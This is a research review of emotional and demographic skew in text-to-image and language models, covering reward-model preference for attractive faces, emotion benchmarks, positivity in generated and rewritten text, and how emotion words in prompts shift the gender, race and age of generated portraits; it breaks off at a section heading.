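Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, provide evidence for a preferred look. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and said that AI had generated every face, although two in each set were photographs of real people. Between those two photographs, participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher. This tendency appeared even among people told to judge image quality, and was stronger among those told to follow their aesthetic preference. However, participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so the ranking could have influenced the ratings.

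Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 faces one attribute at a time, covering 40 attributes, and measured how reward scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models, from 0.49 in MPS to 0.68 in HPSv2.1. In the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. Smiling, also one of the 40 attributes, was not in the top five for any model. These models appear to reward attractiveness more than smiling.

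A preference for attractive faces could still lower the scores of images showing negative emotion. Anger and fear contort a face, which may make it less attractive to viewers. This would fit the editing test, where all three preference models did better on sadness, usually a milder expression, than on anger or fear. Mannering and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their editing method can also alter attributes other than the intended one, but attractiveness still correlated with HPSv3's scores at 0.35 in two collections of unedited photographs.

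The same study shows that a reward model can override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used the reward model HPSv2.1 to guide the choice of the random noise from which each image starts. PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, producing faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by another model. After 20 steps of guidance, that average rose to 0.87, and the reward score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images now contradicted the prompt.

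### Human ratings of requested emotions

The *EmoGenie* benchmark covers more generators than Guo and colleagues' emotion test and uses human raters. Xing and colleagues gave eight generators 50 scenes for each of eight evoked emotions. The table shows how often the requested emotion received the most votes from raters, including ties.

| Requested emotion | Range across generators | Average | GPT-Image-2 |
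|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 88–100% | 95% | 100% |
| Excitement | 74–84% | 81% | 84% |
| Disgust | 54–88% | 78% | 84% |
| Fear | 56–92% | 77% | 90% |
| Sadness | 54–94% | 74% | 94% |
| Awe | 62–80% | 72% | 76% |
| Amusement | 42–74% | 58% | 52% |
| Anger | 0–38% | 16% | 22% |

The four positive emotions succeeded 76% of the time on average and the four negative ones 61%. Anger accounts for all of this apparent lean toward positive emotion, since the other three negative emotions also average 76%.

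When images failed to evoke anger, raters often chose disgust, which is also negative, so these failures don't look like a positive lean either. Some of the prompts would have been difficult for a human artist as well. One describes "a freshly painted wall with graffiti sprayed across it", and even an accurate picture of that may not make anyone angry. The weaker generators provide better evidence of a positive lean. When their scenes failed to evoke the requested fear or sadness, raters tended to choose awe or contentment.

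When prompted for people showing emotion, every generator succeeded with happiness at least 96% of the time. GPT-Image-2 succeeded with fear 87% of the time, but none of the other seven did so more than 47% of the time. Guo and colleagues found a similar result, except that raters here often mistook the failed attempts at fear for surprise. Happiness is also the easiest label to get right, because it is the only clearly positive one on the list and no other label is similar to it.

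Xing and colleagues' results also show the limits of using AI models as raters. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 50% of the questions about the emotions that single images evoke, compared with 38% for guessing. It named the emotion correctly 74% of the time but scored only 39% on arousal and 28% on dominance. The naming score overstates its ability, because the question set leaves out images on which the human vote was tied. GPT-5.5 did better with faces, naming the person's emotion correctly 87% of the time. Using a model to judge faces, as Guo and colleagues did, is therefore more defensible than using one to judge the mood of a scene, though they used BLIP, a much older model that was not part of this test.

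People find scenes harder too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, human raters' agreement was 0.68 for expressed emotion and 0.45 for evoked emotion.

### Comparing the results with the finding on fear

The difference between expressed and evoked emotion may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' result conflicts with Mehta and Buntain's. In the human ratings, Seedream 5.0 succeeded with only 20% of the prompts for frightened people but 92% of the prompts for frightening scenes. Whether it appears to avoid fear therefore depends on whether the test uses faces or scenes. GPT-Image-2 did well on both, so not every model has this gap.

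The two studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues tested whether a requested emotion appears, which is close to a true-positive rate. Mehta and Buntain relied mainly on the false-positive rate, which is how often fear appears when the prompt didn't request it. A generator could do badly on both measures if it drew calm faces when users asked for frightened ones and also made ordinary kitchens look frightening.

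Xing and colleagues' figures limit how often GPT-Image-2, a recent model, could have evoked fear when asked for another emotion. Its images for the seven emotions other than fear failed 27% of the time on average. Even if all the failed images had evoked fear, that rate would still be below the nearly 40% false-positive rate for Stable Diffusion in Mehta and Buntain's study. The real rate is probably far lower, because most of the failures were for anger and amusement, and raters often took anger for disgust and amusement for contentment. For the other five emotions, the rate is at most 12%. This is good evidence against a general tendency to make everything frightening. But all these prompts called for a definite mood, and a generator might follow a clear request yet still add fear when the prompt leaves the mood open.

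The prompts are another likely cause of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues started from neutral descriptions of people, while Mehta and Buntain used fantasy-heavy requests from early Stable Diffusion users, some of which implied a dark mood that a text classifier could miss. When Mehta and Buntain repeated the test with GPT-Image-1.5 and SDXL, fear again had the highest true-positive and false-positive rates in both models, and joy again came second. Three generators with different training gave nearly the same ranking, and the shared prompts and emotion classifier may explain this as much as the generators do.

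The generators don't divide neatly into older, lightly tuned models that lean toward fear and newer, heavily tuned ones that lean toward happiness. GPT-Image-1.5 is a recent commercial model and still showed the skew toward fear. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so we can't tell how much preference tuning it had or what the reward favored. DanceFlux and Flux Krea both date from 2025 but did very differently on negative emotions.

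The kind of reward explains more than the age of the model. A reward that favors polished, attractive images can suppress negative expressions that users ask for, as it seems to have done in DanceFlux. There is no evidence yet on whether it also removes fear that nobody asked for. Researchers could test this by giving Flux Dev and DanceFlux the same prompts with no obvious mood and asking people what they feel when they see the images. Because the two models differ only in the final tuning, any consistent difference in mood would come from that tuning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium allows a similar comparison, since Guo and colleagues also tested a version tuned on PickScore, which favors dim lighting and so might make the images gloomier.

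## Emotional skew in generated text

Language models also go through preference tuning, and people often describe their writing as relentlessly upbeat. The measured results are more mixed, partly because researchers have studied three different tasks: writing a text from scratch, rewriting a person's text, and rating how good or bad an event would feel. Researchers can compare a rewrite with the person's original draft, but for the other two tasks they have to find comparable human texts or ratings.

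### Writing from scratch

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, compared simulated chatroom conversations with real ones. They gave each simulated participant a social role and a topic, and had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek write the messages. The human conversations came from two collections of chats between pairs of paid online workers, who discussed assigned reading or played an assigned persona. Bian and colleagues scored the messages with VADER, a program that looks up words in a sentiment list, adjusts for features such as negation, and rates each text from −1 to +1.

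Nearly every model wrote more positive messages than people did. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other six models. On one of the two collections, o3's scores did not differ significantly from the human ones. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning may produce more human-like emotional patterns. But o3 differs from OpenAI's other models in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

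In a separate word count, people used more emotion words than the models did, even though the models' text scored higher. People also used more words of disagreement and negation, so the simulated conversations seem to have been more positive mainly because they had less friction. VADER may also exaggerate the gap if the models wrote longer messages than the workers. It adds up the scores of the words before compressing the total into its range, so a long friendly message scores higher than a short one in the same tone.

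Simulated participants also respond to one another, which could strengthen a positive tone. When Bian and colleagues varied group size from 2 to 32 using one small Llama model, messages became steadily more positive in groups larger than five. But their human conversations had only two participants, so we can't tell whether people in a large chatroom would do the same.

Other comparisons also find a positive lean, but its size depends on the model. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared people's answers with those of models playing similar people. On a word list that rates happiness from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write in that dialect and compared the results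 with human interviews and tweets. The average VADER score per sentence was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.160 for Meta's Llama 3. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, at 0.260, was clearly more positive than the human text.

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, gives even less support for a general lean toward positive or negative emotion. It reports that studies measuring sentiment consistently found AI text more neutral than human text, but disagreed about whether it was more positive or more negative. Genre seems to matter, as AI-written news articles contained less fear and anger than human ones, while AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional overall. Model size may also matter, since larger versions of Meta's early Llama models produced more negative emotion. Much of this evidence is dated, because 25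 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Only 9 of the 44 tried more than one prompt.

Fiction is a useful test because stories usually need something to go wrong. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which model-written stories were "homogeneously positive" and had less tension than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories. Characters in the models' stories formed close-knit groups on good terms, while the human stories had denser networks of hostile relationships.

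In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated when such a change appears during training. They took 3,353 human stories, most from *The New Yorker*, cut each one off at four points, and had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue it. The first was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The others had gone through one, two or three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The stages were, in order, imitation of example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. A classifier then labeled each sentence with one emotion.

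With post-training, neutral sentences mostly replaced those labeled as conflict and those labeled as surprise or curiosity, while other emotions, including cheerful ones, changed little. The gap between human and model continuations was largest for *The New Yorker*, where about 41% of human-written sentences carried one of these two high-intensity labels, compared with 23% to 27% in two collections of less literary stories. After the final stage of post-training, the model's continuations were similar whichever collection the story came from.

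All four versions share the same initial training, so Li and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about post-training than a comparison of unrelated models. However, part of the change at the first post-training step may be due to the prompt, because the base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction in chat format.

### Rewriting what people wrote

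*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions of student essays with the students' own. University students wrote the 86 essays, for or against self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each student revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions are an unusually good baseline because they show what the original writers did with the same advice.

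They measured emotion with a list that links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment, counting how densely these words occurred. The table shows the change from the first draft when the instruction was simply to revise the essay.

| Kind of word | Models' revisions | Students' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +37% to +54% | Typically under 5% either way |
| Negative | +24% to +38% | Typically under 5% either way |
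| Associated with trust | +17% to +53% | Typically under 5% either way |

Both positive and negative emotional language increased. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their introduction that it roughly doubled, but their figures show a smaller increase. The changes were larger when the models did not see the expert's comments. The researchers also tested what they call minimal edits, but their prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user asks for as few changes as possible.

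Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift toward optimism, but the figures fit intensification better. Suppose a draft has 40 positive and 20 negative words per thousand, and they increase by the midpoints of the reported ranges:

| | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words per thousand | 40 | 58 |
| Negative words per thousand | 20 | 26 |
| All emotional words per thousand | 60 | 84 |
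| Positive share of emotional words | 67% | 69% |

Emotional language increases by about 41%, while the balance between positive and negative barely changes. Even the most uneven combination of the reported figures, a 54% increase in positive language and a 24% increase in negative, would raise the positive share only to 71%.

Like other word lists, this one doesn't account for context, so "accidents" would typically count as negative even in a claim that self-driving cars *reduce* accidents. The density of emotional words can also rise for grammatical reasons. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and articles and similar words by 25% to 50%, and these words rarely carry emotion. If nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rose from 50% to 58% of the text as a result, the density of emotional words would rise by 16% even if the same proportion of those words were emotional. This could explain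 a good part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

A word count can also miss a reversal of meaning. One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The sentence still has one favorable noun and one unfavorable noun, so a count would show almost no change.

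A text can also use more emotional words without being more opinionated. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let some of them use a language model. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote alone.

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding on positive language. Huber and Niklaus had language models improve argumentative texts, including the same collection of essays on self-driving cars, and scored each text from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. For the strongest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average score fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. Among texts whose score changed by more than 20%, 335 became more negative and 211 more positive. Huber and Niklaus conclude that they could not identify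 a positivity bias and that the model mostly moved texts toward a neutral tone. The direction of the change may depend on language, because a set of short German arguments became much more positive.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate the balance between positive and negative words from the total amount of emotional language. An overall sentiment score can stay near zero while positive and negative words both become more common. But the studies also used different models and instructions, so the choice of measure may not fully explain their different results. Applying both measures to the same rewritten essays would show how much it explains.

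The skew toward warmth is clearer in emails. According to *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people's emails varied widely in tone, and some were curt or annoyed. When a language model rewrote them, they became more formal and more empathetic, like the emails models write themselves. Many of the originals had the right message in the wrong tone. The rewriting probably helped some of them succeed, and senders may want this kind of skew.

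### Rating how events would feel

In the third task, the model produces a number. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, told models that they were participants in a study and asked how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble. The scale ran from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They ran each of nine post-trained models 30 times, as if it were 30 participants, and described the ratings of an amount *x* with two curves:

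$$R_{\text{win}}(x) = \beta_{\text{gain}}\,x^{\rho_{\text{gain}}}, \qquad R_{\text{lose}}(x) = -\beta_{\text{loss}}\,x^{\rho_{\text{loss}}}$$

Each β is the strength of the rating for £1, and each ρ sets how quickly ratings grow with the amount. With ρ = 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. With ρ = 0.2, a £12 win is rated only 1.6 times as high as a £1 win.

When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, every ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums got strong ratings. In eight of the nine models, β was larger for gains than for losses, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. The gap was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which gave wins of £6 to £12 an average rating of about 50, the maximum, and losses of the same size about −26. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more intensely than gains below about £2, and gains more intensely above that. People who do the same task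 rate gains and losses about equally, and when they choose between gambles, they usually give losses more weight.

The asymmetry depended on how Marks and Vollberg asked for ratings. When two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money. GPT-5-nano's gap between gains and losses disappeared, and Kimi K2.5's went from 3.1 points in favor of gains to 1.4 points in favor of losses. In a second task about stock prices, both models rated gains more intensely than losses when they saw one outcome at a time, but not when they saw all of them. The asymmetry also barely appeared in the models' choices between gambles. But users often ask a chatbot about one event at a time, so ratings made in isolation still matter.

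Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and it too rated gains more intensely than losses (β = 36.9 versus 28.3). The asymmetry may therefore begin before post-training. One possible source is human language, which uses positive emotion words more often than negative ones. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary because it comes from a single base model and an earlier version of the prompts, which did not state the odds of winning. They also stress that the ratings, which show how a model translates outcomes into emotional language, are not evidence that it feels anything.

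Models can understate emotion as well as exaggerate it. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), models read people's accounts of their own experiences and named the emotion. They often chose a weaker word than the writer had used, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". They also overused a few words, including "anxious", "grateful" and "overwhelmed".

### What post-training changes inside a model

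Some evidence suggests that preference tuning rewards positive text. Bian and colleagues found that in two datasets used for such tuning, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive on average than the rejected ones. This doesn't prove that raters like cheerfulness for its own sake. A refusal contains words like "sorry" and "unable", and people may reject it because it doesn't help them.

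In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the other direction by studying the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave them a pattern for the concept of that emotion, such as gloom. The more closely the model's activity at some moment resembles the pattern, the more strongly the model is representing that concept.

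These patterns affect what the model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "blissful" pattern while Claude read about an activity, Claude became more likely to choose that activity over others. Strengthening "hostile" had the opposite effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues then compared the base model with the finished one just before each began its reply. After post-training, the patterns for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, while those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active. Overall, the model moved toward lower valence and lower arousal. For example, when a user called Claude basically perfect, the finished model represented less jubilation than the base model and rejected the praise more bluntly. The researchers suggest that training may have steered the model away from both flattery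 and hostility.

The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions, and much of the base model's pattern of activity remained. But the charged prompts were about situations specific to an AI assistant, such as flattery or the prospect of being shut down, so the results may not apply to stories or essays. The comparison also assumes that each pattern means the same thing in both versions of the model, and it covers only Claude, whose developer has its own ideas about how an assistant should behave.

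Sofroniew and colleagues show that post-training changed how active Claude's representations of gloom are when it is about to answer. A model needs some representation of gloom to write a gloomy character or recognize a gloomy user. None of this shows that Claude feels gloomy, and the researchers say explicitly that their findings do not imply any subjective experience.

### Positivity, intensity and flatness

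"Positivity bias" is a fair description of the simulated conversations and of GPT-4o-mini's writing in Dunlap and McCoy's test, but it describes the evidence as a whole poorly. Rewritten essays gained both positive and negative words, and continued stories became more neutral. Some of the apparent positivity may also come from text becoming less emotional overall. If a story loses half its angry sentences and keeps all its happy ones, the balance becomes more positive even though the story expresses no more happiness. Bian and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models they tested used fewer emotion words than people but still got higher sentiment scores.

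The text and image findings partly agree. Further training seems to have weakened strong negative emotion both in OLMo's stories and in the faces drawn by DanceFlux, the image generator tuned for visual appeal. But another image generator, Flux Krea, showed no such loss for anger or sadness, and post-training made Claude's internal representations gloomier.

The text studies did not find an excess of fear like the one Mehta and Buntain reported. If anything, AI-written news contains less fear than human news. The comparison is loose, though, because most of the text studies measured expressed emotion, while Mehta and Buntain studied evoked emotion. The image studies also have no clear counterpart to the increase in both positive and negative language, since they tested pictures made from prompts. The closest equivalent to rewriting an essay would be editing a photograph that the user supplied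 and comparing the result with the original.

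## How emotional bias differs from demographic bias, and where the two combine

Most measurements of emotional bias so far compare the emotion in a generator's outputs with a baseline, regardless of who appears in them. Demographic audits usually count people by group and ignore the mood. The two biases combine when a generator attaches an emotion to one group more than another, or when naming an emotion in the prompt changes the sort of person it draws.

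### Counting outputs and counting people

Researchers can check the emotion of any output, including a landscape or an empty room, but they can check for demographic bias only in outputs that show people, usually with faces that software can classify. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, downloaded 464,161 images from the collection that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, and analyzed the 79,902 faces that were large enough to classify. Their count of gender, race and age excluded pictures without usable faces, which could still influence the mood of a model's output.

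The possible harm also falls on different people. A generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man misrepresents women, including women who never see the pictures. A generator that makes every landscape gloomy affects the people who look at the landscapes, though probably each only slightly. Demographic bias can also do harm by changing viewers' attitudes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a narrow range of AI-generated faces became more biased about race and gender, while a more inclusive range could reduce those biases.

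### Whether a correct distribution exists

Guo and colleagues argue that work on fair image generation assumes a common target of equal shares for different groups, whereas aesthetics has no correct distribution across outputs. They think a system should simply follow each user's preferences. They count negative emotion among aesthetic choices, so their argument also applies to mood.

The demographic target is less settled than this suggests. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, compare video generators' output with equal shares for seven ethnic groups, about 14% each, but they use this standard to expose skew and don't claim that each group should appear that often. Wei and colleagues instead use the world population, which they estimate is about 11% White. No global statistics on race exist, so they made this estimate by assigning most countries to a single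 racial group. When they compared Western models with the US and European populations, some that had seemed to draw far too many White people came closer to the target. Young adults were overrepresented with either baseline.

Demographic researchers disagree about which population to use as a benchmark, but for emotion there is no population to count. A survey could measure how often people feel afraid, but developers couldn't work out from the result how many frightening pictures a generator should make.

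Users can legitimately choose an emotional or demographic skew for a particular project. A horror studio wants fear, and the illustrator of a novel set in a Senegalese village mostly wants Black characters. The two kinds of skew differ more clearly when many users accept the model's default. If a thousand companies each accept a White man as the default engineer, no single picture looks wrong, but together the pictures leave other people out. If the default landscape is gloomy, the pictures are also skewed as a group, but it is harder to name anyone they leave out. Whether that makes emotional skew less of a fairness problem is a separate question.

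### Where each kind of bias comes from

Guo and colleagues also argue that demographic bias comes mainly from the initial training data, while developers introduce aesthetic bias through preference tuning.

The demographic part of this claim has good support. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a large collection of captioned web images. They found that 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and CLIP models trained on the collection was predictable from how often each gender appeared alongside a category in the text.

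Cai and colleagues compared two video generators with preference-tuned models built on them. They used prompts about everyday activities, such as a person baking cookies, and had other models label the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos.

| Generator | Preference-tuned | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | No | 97% | 74% |
| InstructVideo, built on ModelScope | Yes | 98% | 76% |
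| VideoCrafter-2 | No | 89% | 88% |
| T2V-Turbo, built on VideoCrafter-2 | Yes | 89% | 92% |

These percentages are recalculated from the published scores, and they differ from the paper's account in one respect. Cai and colleagues report that White people were less dominant in T2V-Turbo's videos than in VideoCrafter-2's. Each group's score is its percentage minus an equal share, which they describe as one in seven. But the percentages add up to 100% only if that share is one in five for VideoCrafter-2 and one in four for T2V-Turbo, matching the number of groups that appeared in each model's videos. With those shares added back, the White percentage is nearly the same for both models, and Black people appear in VideoCrafter-2's videos but not in T2V-Turbo's.

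Both original models were heavily skewed, and tuning changed the shares by less than four points. But when a model already shows White people 97% of the time, tuning has little room to make the imbalance worse. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started instead with generated images of particular groups. They paired these images with prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, then adjusted the random noise behind each image to raise its reward score. When the reward model was ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the adjusted images of Black people as White. The experiment did not involve tuning, but tuning uses the same reward models, so it could well push a more balanced generator in the same direction. With CLIP, which was not trained on preference votes, 26% of the images of women were labeled male after adjustment, so some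 of the shift may come from web data too.

The aesthetic part of the claim is too simple, at least for emotion. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that happy and neutral faces dominate LAION-5B, while fear, disgust and surprise are comparatively rare. A model trained on these images could learn to favor smiles over frightened faces before any preference tuning. The finding is about the emotions that faces express, so it doesn't show whether Mehta and Buntain are right to suspect that the training pictures frighten viewers.

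Developers' tastes can also enter a model early, through its training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores visual appeal. The paper argues that the predictor reproduces the "male gaze" of Western art. If so, one filter could affect both how the pictures look and how they portray women.

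### When the prompt names an emotion

The most detailed evidence that the two biases combine comes from Wei and colleagues. They tested eight open image models released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They used seven versions of the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", six with different emotion words and one with no emotion word. Each model generated 1,000 usable faces per version, for a total of 56,000. The program FairFace estimated each face's gender, race and age, and a combination of four other models rated its attractiveness as low, medium or high.

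| Emotion word | Male | White | Black | Asian | Aged 40–59 | Low attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 49% | 8% | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| Happy | 58% | 43% | 19% | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| Sad | 74% | 73% | 3% | 11% | 20% | 21% |
| Surprised | 80% | 84% | 3% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Fearful | 73% | 82% | 4% | 6% | 21% | 27% |
| Disgusted | 91% | 81% | 1% | 2% | 41% | 46% |
| Angry | 95% | 63% | 13% | 2% | 54% | 17% |

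Adding the word "angry" to a neutral prompt changes the gender and age of the generated faces as well as their expression. The share of female faces falls from 42% to 5%, and the share of middle-aged faces rises from 8% to more than half. Averaged over gender, race and age, the total variation distance from the neutral prompt is 0.48 for anger and 0.17 for happiness.

Wei and colleagues conclude that negative emotion words lead the models to draw older White men. This describes the averages for sadness, fear and disgust well, but anger less well, because the Black share rose along with the White share and only the Asian share fell. Surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, shifted gender and race more than sadness did and almost eliminated middle-aged people from the images. Wei and colleagues suggest that arousal may matter as well as valence. The study tested only one positive word,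 so we can't tell whether "proud" or "excited" would leave the gender balance unchanged, as "happy" did.

People tend to stereotype anger and disgust as male and sadness and fear as female, but these models drew more men for all four emotions.

The classifier rated 46% of the disgusted faces low in attractiveness, compared with 3.4% of the neutral ones. Some of this increase could come from the model drawing older people, since neutral middle-aged faces were also rated lower than neutral young ones. Age explains little of the increase for disgust, because the low-rated share rose by about 32 points among both young and middle-aged faces. It explains more for anger, where the share rose by 14 points overall but by only 8.5 among young faces and 2.6 among middle-aged ones.

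The preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found is unlikely to fully explain why reward models undervalue negative emotion. All four negative emotions lowered attractiveness in these ratings, but sadness lowered it more than anger did, while the preference-trained reward models in Guo and colleagues' test handled sadness better than anger.

### Western and Chinese models

Negative emotion words shifted gender, race and age in the same directions in the Western and Chinese models, though sometimes by different amounts. "Disgusted" raised the male share by 26 percentage points in the Western models and 40 in the Chinese ones. Without an emotion word, most of the Chinese models also drew too many White people, even in response to Chinese prompts. The exception was Tencent's Hunyuan, whose faces were about 90% Asian.

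Wei and colleagues also found that the average Western and average Chinese outputs were far more alike than the individual models within each group. This comparison exaggerates the similarity, because averaging very different models cancels out their differences. Women made up 3% of the neutral faces from one Western model, Proteus, and 95% of those from another, SANA. The most common face was a young White man in the Western average and a young Asian woman in the Chinese one. The two groups did not differ significantly in the amount of bias, but with four models per group, the test could only have detected a very large difference. The shared direction of the emotional shifts is stronger evidence that the models behave alike.

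### Checks on the labels

A classifier that mislabeled angry women as men would produce the same pattern. To test for this, Wei and colleagues generated another 4,000 faces per emotion from prompts that specified gender, race and age, and compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. FairFace labeled at least 97% of women and men correctly under every emotion, and mislabeled no more than 2% of Asian faces as White. Most of its age errors put a face in a neighboring age group. These errors are much too small to explain the shift toward men or the loss of Asian faces.

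One of the checks is less reassuring than Wei and colleagues suggest. FairFace recognized 80% of White faces under "disgusted" but only 70% under "happy", which would make White people seem more common among disgusted faces even if their true share were equal. If 60% of the faces were White under both prompts, this difference would produce counts of 48% and 42%, a much smaller gap than the actual 81% and 43%.

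The researchers replaced any image in which software could not find a face. They replaced 29% of the "fearful" images from the Chinese model Wan2.1 and 21% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, often because the person's hands covered the face. The results for fear therefore describe only frightened people whose faces were visible.

The categories are also coarse. FairFace has only two gender categories, and Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one group because the software often confused them. In a separate test with generated faces, 19 human raters also confused these three groups, but correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time. The study therefore can't show whether anger, for example, appears mainly on Middle Eastern men's faces. The attractiveness ratings are even less reliable, with errors on 23% of female faces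 and 9% of male ones.

### Training data and the wording of prompts

Wei and colleagues suspect that the models learned these associations from their training data. The faces in LAION-5B partly support this. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues scored associations in the dataset from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, and found a score of 0.42 between men and anger. If 60% of all the faces are male, that score means about 77% of the angry faces are male. Young people are also underrepresented among angry and disgusted faces in LAION-5B, as they were in the generated portraits.

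Other associations in the data don't match the models' output. Happiness is associated with women in LAION-5B, but the word "happy" did not change the models' gender balance. Older people are underrepresented among sad and frightened faces in the data, yet the models drew more middle-aged people when prompted with those emotions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also relied on a classifier that identifies facial expressions correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and most of the eight models' developers have not disclosed enough about their training for a direct test.

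The wording of a prompt may matter as much as data. Dogan and colleagues ran loops in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large redrew photographs from a description of the person's emotion. In one collection of angry faces, women made up 34% of the people in the original photographs and 84% in the redrawn ones. Wei and colleagues tested eight models, including a smaller version of the same generator, and only 5% of the angry faces across all eight were female. The two studies used different software to label gender, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A long description of an expression seems to produce different people than the single word "angry" does. Wei and colleagues did find that "unhappy" and "sad" gave nearly the same mix of genders and races, but both are single words in the same short template.

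### Emotion and groups in text

Girrbach and colleagues found that the text accompanying images contained crime-related and negative content more often than expected for men and for people who looked Black or Middle Eastern. Abdel Magid and colleagues report a similar pattern in VQAScore, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. It ranked White faces above Black ones for positive descriptions and Black faces above White ones for negative descriptions. Many of these descriptions concern traits such as warmth or competence, so they do not test emotion directly. The results still show why a falling share of Black people among sad and fearful portraits does not prove that image models treat Black people favorably.

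In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine research models, using three designs and three collections of text. They gave each model the opening words of Wikipedia passages about people of different genders and ethnic groups, then compared the sentiment of its continuations with that of the real passages. Among the ethnic groups, Hispanic and Latino Americans had the highest share of negative passages in Wikipedia (12.6%), and Asian Americans had the highest share of positive ones (44.3%).

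Most of the models were less negative about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia was. Models trained on FineWeb, a general web text dataset, tended to be more positive about every ethnic group, while models trained on medical literature tended to be more neutral. Most models also became more positive about both men and women, often more so about women. The same outputs can therefore show both an overall skew and a difference between groups. None of these models had gone through preference tuning, which is further evidence that a positive skew can begin before it.

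Wei and colleagues' audit covers gender, race, age and attractiveness, so it cannot show how image models portray disabled, poor or mentally ill people. These traits are often invisible in a portrait, so a face classifier would be little help. Researchers would have to name the traits in the prompt and have people judge the emotion in the images. The Llama 3.1 experiment is a good reason to run such a test, because the model labeled over a quarter of all emotions as frustration when given the persona of a physically disabled person.

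### The language of the prompt

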